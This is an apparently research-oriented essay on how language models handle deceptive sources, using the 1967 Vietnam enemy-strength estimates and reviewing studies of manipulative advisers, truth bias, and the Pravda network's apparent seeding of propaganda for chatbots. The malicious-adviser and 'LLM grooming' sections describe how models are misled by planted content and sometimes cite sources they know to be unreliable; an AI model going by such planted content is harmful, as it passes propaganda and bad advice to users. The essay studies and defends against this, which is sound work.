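| One report, from a body that is certainly honest | 4% |
| One report, with a 60% chance that the body conceals | 22% |
| Five outlets repeating that report, understood as one source | 22% |
| Five outlets, each mistaken for a separate body with a 60% chance of concealing | 5% |
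| Five outlets, mistaken for independent and honest reports | 0.0006% |

A reader who allows for concealment can therefore still go wrong by miscounting the independent sources. In the spring of 1967, for example, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara got a second opinion on enemy strength in Vietnam by asking the CIA for its own assessments. After the September compromise, MACV, the CIA and two other intelligence organisations all supported one set of figures. Their agreement came from bargaining, so it was much weaker evidence than four separate counts would have been.

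Proof of concealment doesn't prove that there is a hazard. If the reader learns that the body always reports "safe", the report gives no information and the chance of a hazard returns to 30%. Raising it above that takes evidence about the water itself, or a reason to think that the body conceals more often when there is a hazard. If it conceals in 80% of cases with a hazard and 20% of cases without one, learning that it concealed raises the chance to 63%. Similarly, the 300,000 ceiling was a reason to distrust MACV's total, but the case for a higher total rested on the captured documents.

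A reader can also be too suspicious. If the body is honest, a reader who assumes a 60% chance of concealment remains at 22% instead of 4%, and may pay for bottled water or new tests that the town doesn't need. The result depends heavily on the chance of concealment, which checking the report's details does little to estimate.

### What each technique misses

A chatbot with access to everything public in December 1967 would have had MACV's announcement that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000, but not the November estimate, which was secret.

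Retrieval would find that announcement, newspaper stories that repeated it, and Westmoreland's speech of 21 November, in which he described the enemy's strength as steadily declining. The passages contain a clear figure, so they would pass a test of sufficient context. A citation to the announcement would pass reference grounding because the announcement exists, and content grounding because it contains the figure. Claim lookup would find the same documents and mark the answer as supported.

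Repeated samples would all give 242,000, so semantic entropy, which measures agreement between samples, would not flag the figure. A second model from another developer would probably give the same figure, because it was trained on the same newspapers. A probe would do no better if its training labels came from web searches, as in the work of Obeso and colleagues, because a claim is then labelled genuine if published sources support it.

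Training can make the problem worse. Suppose the answer key gives the official figure, 242,000, and the developer uses the three-way reward. Seven of the eight attempts in a group give that figure. The eighth says the true total was probably much higher, and the judge marks it wrong. The average reward is 0.75 and the eighth attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, so training makes that reply much less likely. The model learns to reproduce the official record whether or not it is true, because the reward doesn't measure the record's accuracy.

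Calibration depends on the answer key in the same way. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 95% confidence, and 95 of the answers match the key. If ten of those 95 match official figures that someone falsified, only 85 answers are true. An auditor using the key would measure a calibration error of 0, although the error against the facts is 0.10.

Part of this is a problem of wording, which a developer can fix. A model can be 99% sure that MACV announced a total of 242,000 and much less sure that there were 242,000 enemy troops. Attributing a disputed or self-interested figure to whoever issued it separates these two claims, and the answer should state which one its confidence figure covers. But attribution doesn't show how far the issuer can be trusted.

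Prompts for counterarguments mostly draw on opinions that people have already published. In late 1967, a list of pros and cons might well have covered whether the war was worth fighting and whether the bombing was working, with both sides using the official total. Having several copies of a model debate the question would have the same limitation, since none of them would have had access to the captured documents.

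A user could write a more pointed prompt, asking who produced the figure, how a higher one would have harmed them and which groups they left out. The model's answer might then include the point that MACV had a strong interest in showing progress. However, nearly every organisation has an interest in its own figures, and a model can cast doubt on an honest figure just as fluently. Without evidence from outside the organisation, such a prompt may lower trust in honest and dishonest sources alike.

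Asking for balance has a similar limit. Moïse notes that CBS gave little airtime to witnesses who denied any distortion, which is normally bad journalism, but he concludes from later evidence that the witnesses CBS favoured were the accurate ones. An answer that gave each side equal space would have looked fairer but been less accurate.

### The accuracy paradox

If techniques that improve factual accuracy don't reduce deception, they may also make it harder to notice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that the more factually authoritative a model appears, the more it encourages false certainty and uncritical reliance. They call this the accuracy paradox. The paper, a version of their preprint *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models* that compares EU and US law, also argues that narrow accuracy measures can reduce obvious hallucinations while obscuring manipulation and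 limiting the range of views people encounter.

Li and colleagues point out that European data protection authorities treat accuracy as the main remedy for hallucination. Sweden's authority, for example, highlights retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. Li and colleagues want regulators to consider trustworthiness, users' autonomy and diversity of sources as well as accuracy. Their definition of hallucination is also broader than the one used in most tests, and includes biased, oversimplified and flattering answers. The chatbot's answer about the 208,000 could count as a hallucination under this definition, even though it passes a test that compares claims with sources.

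The argument is conceptual, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how often it does. The harm depends partly on how much less readers check a model's answers when the model improves. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 answers contain ordinary errors and 5 accurately repeat a misleading record. Readers know that the model is unreliable, so they check its answers and catch 15 of the ordinary errors and 2 of the misleading answers, which leaves them with 8 false beliefs. A better model makes only 4 ordinary errors but still repeats the 5 misleading records. If readers stop checking, they end up with 9 false beliefs and hold them more confidently.

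If the readers had caught only 10 of the ordinary errors to begin with, they would have had 13 false beliefs, and the better model would have helped them. The paradox therefore arises only if people were checking carefully and accuracy made them stop. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's trust without improving their judgement, which suggests that readers respond to superficial signs of reliability. But the researchers didn't test whether people check less as a model becomes more accurate.

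### When the deception is already in the record

The Vietnam case also supports an objection to this line of argument. People did expose the ceiling, and their evidence is now public. A good search today finds Adams's article, the CIA's history and the trial documents. Even the official Vietnam War Commemoration site tells the story of the memorandum in the safe, in *Week of December 21*. In his introduction to Adams's memoir, *New Introduction by John Prados*, Prados judges that Adams has prevailed and that Moïse's recent book completely accepts Adams's thesis. A model that retrieves these sources, cites them correctly and gives them suitable weight will answer far better than one that doesn't.

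Accuracy also helps an investigator find a deception. Adams succeeded by comparing exact numbers, 50,000 with 4,500 and 11,000 with 1,400, and by noticing that a supposedly current estimate never changed. In her New York Review of Books essay on the Pentagon Papers, the philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that lies are often more plausible than reality because the liar knows what the audience expects to hear. She added that no set of falsehoods is large enough to cover all the facts. Facts that the lies don't cover show up as discrepancies, and a model that reads numbers reliably could search for them in far more documents than Adams's file of 600 bulletins. It would need access to those documents, which in 1966 were inside the government.

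The objection is weakest when an answer matters most. Someone deciding in December 1967 whether to support the war would have gained little from a better search engine, because the first newspaper report of the dispute didn't appear until March 1968, four months after the November estimate and after the Tet Offensive had begun. Adams's article came out seven years later, and MACV's former intelligence officers didn't testify in court until February 1985.

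Even now, search results depend on the wording of the query. A search for "enemy strength in South Vietnam, November 1967" can return the official total without the dispute over it. A search for "order of battle controversy" will find the dispute, but only someone who already suspects a problem would type that. A system could automatically run the second kind of search for any figure whose publisher had a stake in it. This would take little compute and would catch many deceptions that others have already exposed.

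The opened files don't settle whether the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered Carver to accept the compromise. Komer and Adams said that he did, Carver denied it, and Helms couldn't remember sending such a cable. A well-calibrated answer should report that disagreement rather than give only the most quotable version.

Developers could also use exposed cases to estimate how often official figures are false, and lower the model's confidence accordingly, but the estimate would be too low because it omits undiscovered deceptions. If investigators have shown that 2% of a certain kind of figure was falsified, and they uncover half of all such falsifications, the true rate is 4%, but nobody knows what share they uncover. Famous cases also make poor tests, since a model may have memorised Adams's story without being able to recognise the same pattern in unfamiliar documents. Experiments on how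 models treat sources with a motive to mislead therefore need new material.

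## How models handle deceptive sources

Source vigilance means deciding how much to trust a statement based on the speaker's knowledge, incentives and record. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) contrasts it with vigilance toward content, or judging whether a message fits what the listener already knows. Judging the content is usually safer because anyone can claim to be an expert, but outsiders often can't check an institution's figures and have to judge the institution instead.

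Researchers have tested models on paid recommendations, malicious advice, fake reviews and propaganda sites. There seems to be no published experiment on whether models recognise real institutions that misled the public.

### Allowing for a speaker's motives

Suppose a financial adviser earns a commission of 10 if a client buys fund A and nothing if she buys fund B. Fund A is worth 2 to the client and fund B is worth 6. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used a model from psychology in which a speaker weighs both sides' interests:

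joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. An adviser with a λ of 0.9 values fund A at 2.8 and fund B at 5.4, so he recommends B. With a λ of 0.2, the values are 8.4 and 1.2, so he recommends A. A client who knows about the commission should therefore learn little from a recommendation of fund A unless she trusts the adviser.

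Wu and colleagues had language models rate a speaker's trustworthiness, how much the speaker stood to gain and the quality of the recommended product, each in a separate conversation. They then calculated how a rational listener would rate the product given the same ratings of trustworthiness and incentive. The table shows the correlation between these calculated ratings and the models' own product ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The ranges cover four prompt wordings.

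| Model | Invented scenarios | Real YouTube sponsorships | Same, with a reminder about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The invented scenarios covered finance, real estate and medicine, with 16 speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned. The sponsorships were 300 transcripts with the brand names removed. The reminder was for the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives.

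Wu and colleagues conclude that vigilance weakens in realistic settings, partly because other information distracts the model. The drop in correlation is too large to dismiss, but the two tests also differ in ways that would lower it by themselves. In the scenarios, the model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, which made the differences between them obvious, but it rated each sponsorship in a separate conversation. Every YouTube channel was also a paid promoter, so incentives probably varied less than in the scenarios.

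The correlations also measure consistency, not accuracy, so a model that trusted every fraudster and rated their products highly would score well. The study shows that a model can use information about motives when a prompt sets it out clearly, and that a reminder recovers some of this ability in messier text.

Reasoning models did worse in the invented scenarios, with correlations of about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. All these models are now old.

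### Following malicious advice

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks where trusting the wrong source has bad consequences. The models had to find a safe download among real websites that also hosted viruses, pick the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised them. It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

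Robinson and colleagues tried two protections. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be helpful or manipulative. The other was a "vigilance harness", a program that prompts the model, in separate contexts, for the action the adviser recommends, how good that action would be, and what the model would do without advice. The table gives approximate success rates in per cent, calculated from the average changes they report.

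| Adviser | No protection | Warning | Harness | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 31 | 49 | 67 | 71 |
| Helpful | 91 | 76 | 74 | 71 |

Malicious advice more than halved the success rate. The harness repaired most of the damage, but on these averages it kept about 3 of the 20 percentage points that good advice added. Ignoring the adviser would have worked about as well as using the harness. Robinson and colleagues nevertheless say that the harness largely retains the benefit of good advice.

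The way the harness calculates trust explains this result. Trust starts at 0.5, and the model rates the recommended action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). After one piece of advice with a positive rating v, trust is 0.5 + v²/4. The harness follows advice that differs from the model's own choice only if trust exceeds an estimate of the model's ability, which was typically about 0.7. To exceed 0.7, the advice needs a rating above 0.89, but the models rated helpful advice at 0.54 on average. Two of the three tasks involved a single decision, so a good adviser could not build up trust in those tasks.

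The ratings are more encouraging. Malicious advice averaged −0.47, so the models could usually tell good advice from bad when a prompt asked them to judge an action. They mostly failed to make that judgement unprompted, which fits the improvement that Wu and colleagues got from a simple reminder.

If trusting a malicious adviser and rejecting an honest one are equally harmful, the harness does better than trusting every adviser only when more than about a third of them are malicious. That threshold would be much lower if one bad decision could wipe a computer. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used only four website tasks and ten tasks of each other kind. It also gave the model one adviser at a time, whereas someone investigating an institution can compare several sources.

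### Which web pages persuade a model

A system that answers from web search has to choose between pages that disagree. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of real passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They counted how often the models gave each passage's answer, then edited passages to see what changed the result.

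Adding scientific references or a more objective tone to a passage either had no effect or made it slightly less persuasive to models. Making it look more relevant to the user's question made it considerably more persuasive. One effective edit added no evidence, only an opening sentence saying that the text was about that question.

A model that ignores a page's references isn't necessarily making a mistake, because a deceptive page can add references too. The greater problem is that relevance is easy to fake. An institution that titles a page with the exact question people ask may have an advantage over an independent report that answers it on page 80.

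Wan and colleagues removed the web address and publication date from the passages and told the models to use only the text, so they didn't test whether a model would trust a regulator over a manufacturer. The models date from 2023, and GPT-4 was already an exception to one of the findings on relevance. Designers can avoid part of the problem by giving the model each passage's publisher and date, but the model then has to use them. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that the confidence of the models it tested didn't properly reflect how unreliable their evidence was.

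### Leaning towards belief or disbelief

Researchers have also asked models to judge directly whether someone is lying. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one noted that the text might be deceptive, and one stated that half of the texts were deceptive.

A model can catch more lies simply by calling more people liars. Signal detection theory separates this from a real improvement by calculating

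d′ = z(share of lies caught) − z(share of truths called lies)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell lies from truths. The table adds d′ to the results for two of the models.

| Model and prompt | Lies caught (%) | Truths called lies (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral | 33 | 8 | 0.97 |
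| Claude 3.5 Haiku, "might be deceptive" | 43 | 26 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, "half are deceptive" | 50 | 39 | 0.28 |
| o3, neutral | 59 | 25 | 0.90 |
| o3, "might be deceptive" | 75 | 26 | 1.32 |
| o3, "half are deceptive" | 60 | 26 | 0.90 |

Raising suspicion made Haiku accuse more people and become worse at telling who was lying. The reasoning model o3 did better after the mild warning, but this may be chance, since the gain disappeared with the more explicit warning.

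Among the main models, the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews truthful and the others 71%. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that people judged 59–64% of statements truthful, so the reasoning models were no more trusting than people, although Barkett and colleagues say that both figures are above human levels. Individual models varied widely, with GPT-4.1 at 91% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 45%.

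A model's bias towards belief or disbelief can also reverse with the setting. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people in 12 studies. According to Michigan State University's account, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), the model caught 85.8% of lies in one study but recognised only 19.5% of truths. It called most people liars and barely distinguished lies from truths (d′ of about 0.2). When people talked about their friends, it tended to believe them.

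Prompts for step-by-step reasoning don't have a consistent effect. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that they pushed smaller models, especially Mistral 7B, towards disbelief, while larger models such as GPT-4o kept leaning towards belief.

### Blanket distrust

Instructing overly trusting models to be sceptical may do little to improve their accuracy. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) had models judge statements using different theories of deception. The share of statements they judged truthful ranged from 32% under the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, to 88% under truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume others are honest. Across all the theories, accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%.

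An instruction can therefore make a model more or less trusting without much improving its ability to tell deceptive sources from honest ones. This matters even more when deception is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 company reports are deceptive and that a model does as well on them as o3 did on hotel reviews after the mild warning. It would flag 15 deceptive reports and 255 honest ones, so 94% of its flags would be wrong. For half of its flags to be right while it still caught 15 deceptive reports, it could wrongly flag at most about 1.5% of the honest ones.

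Software built to detect lies is often wrong. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 models that detect lies in text and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. After adjusting for differences between studies, they found that large language models did no better than older statistical methods.

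Deception by institutions is probably even harder to detect, because these tests mostly look for signs in the wording that a person is making something up. If someone else chose what to count in order to mislead, a press officer who believes the resulting false figure will write about it as an honest person would.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case of models repeating a deceptive source is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, cites estimates that the network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers think the network is aimed mainly at chatbots, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

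In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three styles it called innocent, leading and malign. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of replies, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%.

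The one-third rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because NewsGuard chose claims it knew were circulating and designed some of its questions to put pressure on the chatbots. A chatbot that repeated a claim also didn't necessarily get it from the network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that the network copies its material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and others. The chatbot could have picked up the claim from any of them.

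Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025), in *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods*, tested whether models cited the network. Across seven prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o cited it five times and o3 cited it twice. When asked, both models could explain that the network was an unreliable source of propaganda. Freuden and colleagues argue that the models failed to draw the obvious conclusion and look for other sources. With only seven prompts, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance, but even one such citation shows that a model can cite a source it is able to identify as unreliable. The advice experiment had a similar result.

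Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In what they call a small-scale analysis, they found that chatbots occasionally cited Kremlin-linked sites but saw little evidence of grooming. They attribute such citations to "data voids", subjects on which credible sources have published little, so a search may return propaganda because there is hardly anything else to find.

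Freuden and colleagues' examples fit this explanation quite well. The Bucha massacre has been covered extensively, and GPT-4o firmly rejected the lie that it was staged, without reporting a web search. It cited the network when it searched for less familiar subjects, such as missile strikes on the city of Sumy in April 2025. For those strikes, it cited an October 2024 article about earlier ones.

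The two explanations are also compatible. A data void lets propaganda easily reach the top of search results, and a network that publishes millions of articles can fill many voids. In *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids for this reason. The dispute is mainly about how much of the effect is deliberate, which can't be determined from a chatbot's citations.

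The remedy for false claims depends on whether they come from search results or from the model's parameters. One way to tell is to ask the model the same questions with search on and off, on subjects with plentiful and scarce coverage. If the errors appear only with search and scarce coverage, the operator can block the sites that supplied them or have the model say that it found no reliable source. If they appear without search, the training data is the more likely cause.

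The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data, along with other domains that were on lists of disinformation sources or under EU sanctions. They believe nobody had previously taken such steps against Russian state propaganda when training a language model. Blocking domains takes little effort, but it works only on sources that someone has already identified, and state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, according to Lawfare. Blocking also misses copies on other sites. Developers are unlikely to block a national statistics office or a large company's website, so this method offers little protection against deception by a normally respectable institution.

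### Tracing a claim to its source

A user can ask a model to investigate a source instead of telling it to trust or distrust sources in general. Suppose a care home company says that falls among its residents dropped by 40% last year, and six news sites report the claim.

The model should first trace a claim to its origin. If six articles only repeat a company's press release, they count as one source. The model should then list who gains from the claim. If the company is bidding for a council contract, for example, that is a reason to check the claim but not evidence that it is false.

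Next, the model should list the records that ought to exist if the claim is true. If falls have decreased, for example, there should be fewer ambulance call-outs and broken hips. A missing record matters only if the search would probably have found it. If a true claim would leave a findable record 80% of the time and a false one 20%, failing to find it cuts the odds that the claim is true to a quarter of what they were. If the records are usually confidential and the chances are 10% and 5%, failing to find one lowers the odds by only about 5%.

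The model should also compare explanations that predict different things.

| Explanation | Recorded falls | Broken hips | Falls per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care improved | Down | Down | Down |
| Staff stopped recording minor falls | Down | Unchanged | Down |
| The company closed some homes | Down | Down | Unchanged |

Lastly, the answer should include what would change its estimate. Here, the number of broken hips and the number of residents would distinguish the three explanations, so the model should search for or request them. If neither is available, the answer should attribute the 40% to the company and note that no independent source has confirmed it.

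The evidence that these steps improve a model's answers is thin.

| Step | Evidence from tests on models |
|---|---|
| Trace the claim to its origin | None known |
| Count independent origins | None known, though the probability argument for it is sound |
| List incentives | A reminder made ratings more consistent with motives (Wu and colleagues); a warning helped against bad advice but wasted good advice (Robinson and colleagues) |
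| Say which records should exist | None known |
| Compare rival explanations | Listing pros and cons improved forecasts slightly, perhaps by chance |
| State what would change the estimate | Made forecasts worse when the model couldn't search; untested with search |

It is probably best to run the steps in separate conversations. Robinson and colleagues had the model rate an action without seeing the adviser's message, so persuasive wording could not affect the rating. For the care homes, the model could extract the claim and its origin in one conversation, then work out which records to expect in another, without seeing the press release. A person should check the result before anyone publishes an accusation.

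### Designing a fair test

As of late 2026, no public benchmark seems to test whether models can recognise corporate fraud or misleading official statements from the evidence available at the time. Existing research on lie detection is a poor substitute because much of it studies fabrication, whereas institutions often mislead by selecting or omitting facts. Of the reports Loconte and colleagues examined, 64% studied outright fabrication and 42% used fake reviews.

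A fair test would give the model a file of documents that outsiders could have read before someone exposed the deception. For an accounting fraud, the file might include annual reports, press releases, news coverage and competitors' results up to a fixed date. The test should block live web search, since one later article would reveal the answer. The model would estimate the probability that a claim is seriously misleading and identify the documents or missing records that support its estimate.

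At least as many files should come from honest institutions with similar incentives. If every honest case were a dull report and every deceptive one a boast about record profits, a model could score well by distrusting boasts. The honest claims also need confirmation, such as a later audit or independent measurement. Only about 12% of the reports in Loconte and colleagues' review used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify.

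Some institutions are wrong without deceiving anyone. The test should therefore have separate questions on whether the claim is false and whether the institution misled people. A model that spots a false figure but mistakes an honest error for fraud should get credit only for the first judgement.

To keep models from answering from memory, the designers could use cases that came to light after the model's training ended, or change the names and dates. They could then discard any case the model still identifies when asked. They would also need new cases once later models have been trained on the old ones.

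The results should include the share of deceptions missed, the share of honest institutions falsely accused, and the Brier score and AUROC of the probabilities. Overall accuracy is misleading when deceptive cases are rare. Loconte and colleagues predict that when 90% of statements belong to one category, a typical lie detector is right 83.6% of the time, compared with 90% for choosing that category every time. The results should also include an estimate of how many accusations would be false at a realistic rate of deception, as in the example of the 1,000 company reports.

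Each model should be tested with three separate prompts: a plain one, one that tells it to distrust institutions, and one that gives it the source-tracing steps. If the steps lead a model to catch more deceptions only because it also accuses more honest institutions, d′ won't improve. With 100 deceptive cases, the test could detect only large differences between prompts.

The designers should also develop their prompts on material from one kind of institution and test them on material from another, for example company accounts and then official statistics. In Loconte and colleagues' review, only 24% of models were tested on an independent dataset, and those models did about five percentage points worse than models tested on the data used to develop them.

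In some files, the public documents won't contain any clue about whether the institution is being deceptive. Independent reviewers should mark these files in advance, because a model that accused the institution anyway would sometimes be right by luck. The best answer for these files gives a probability close to the usual rate of deception for that kind of institution and lists the records that would settle the question.
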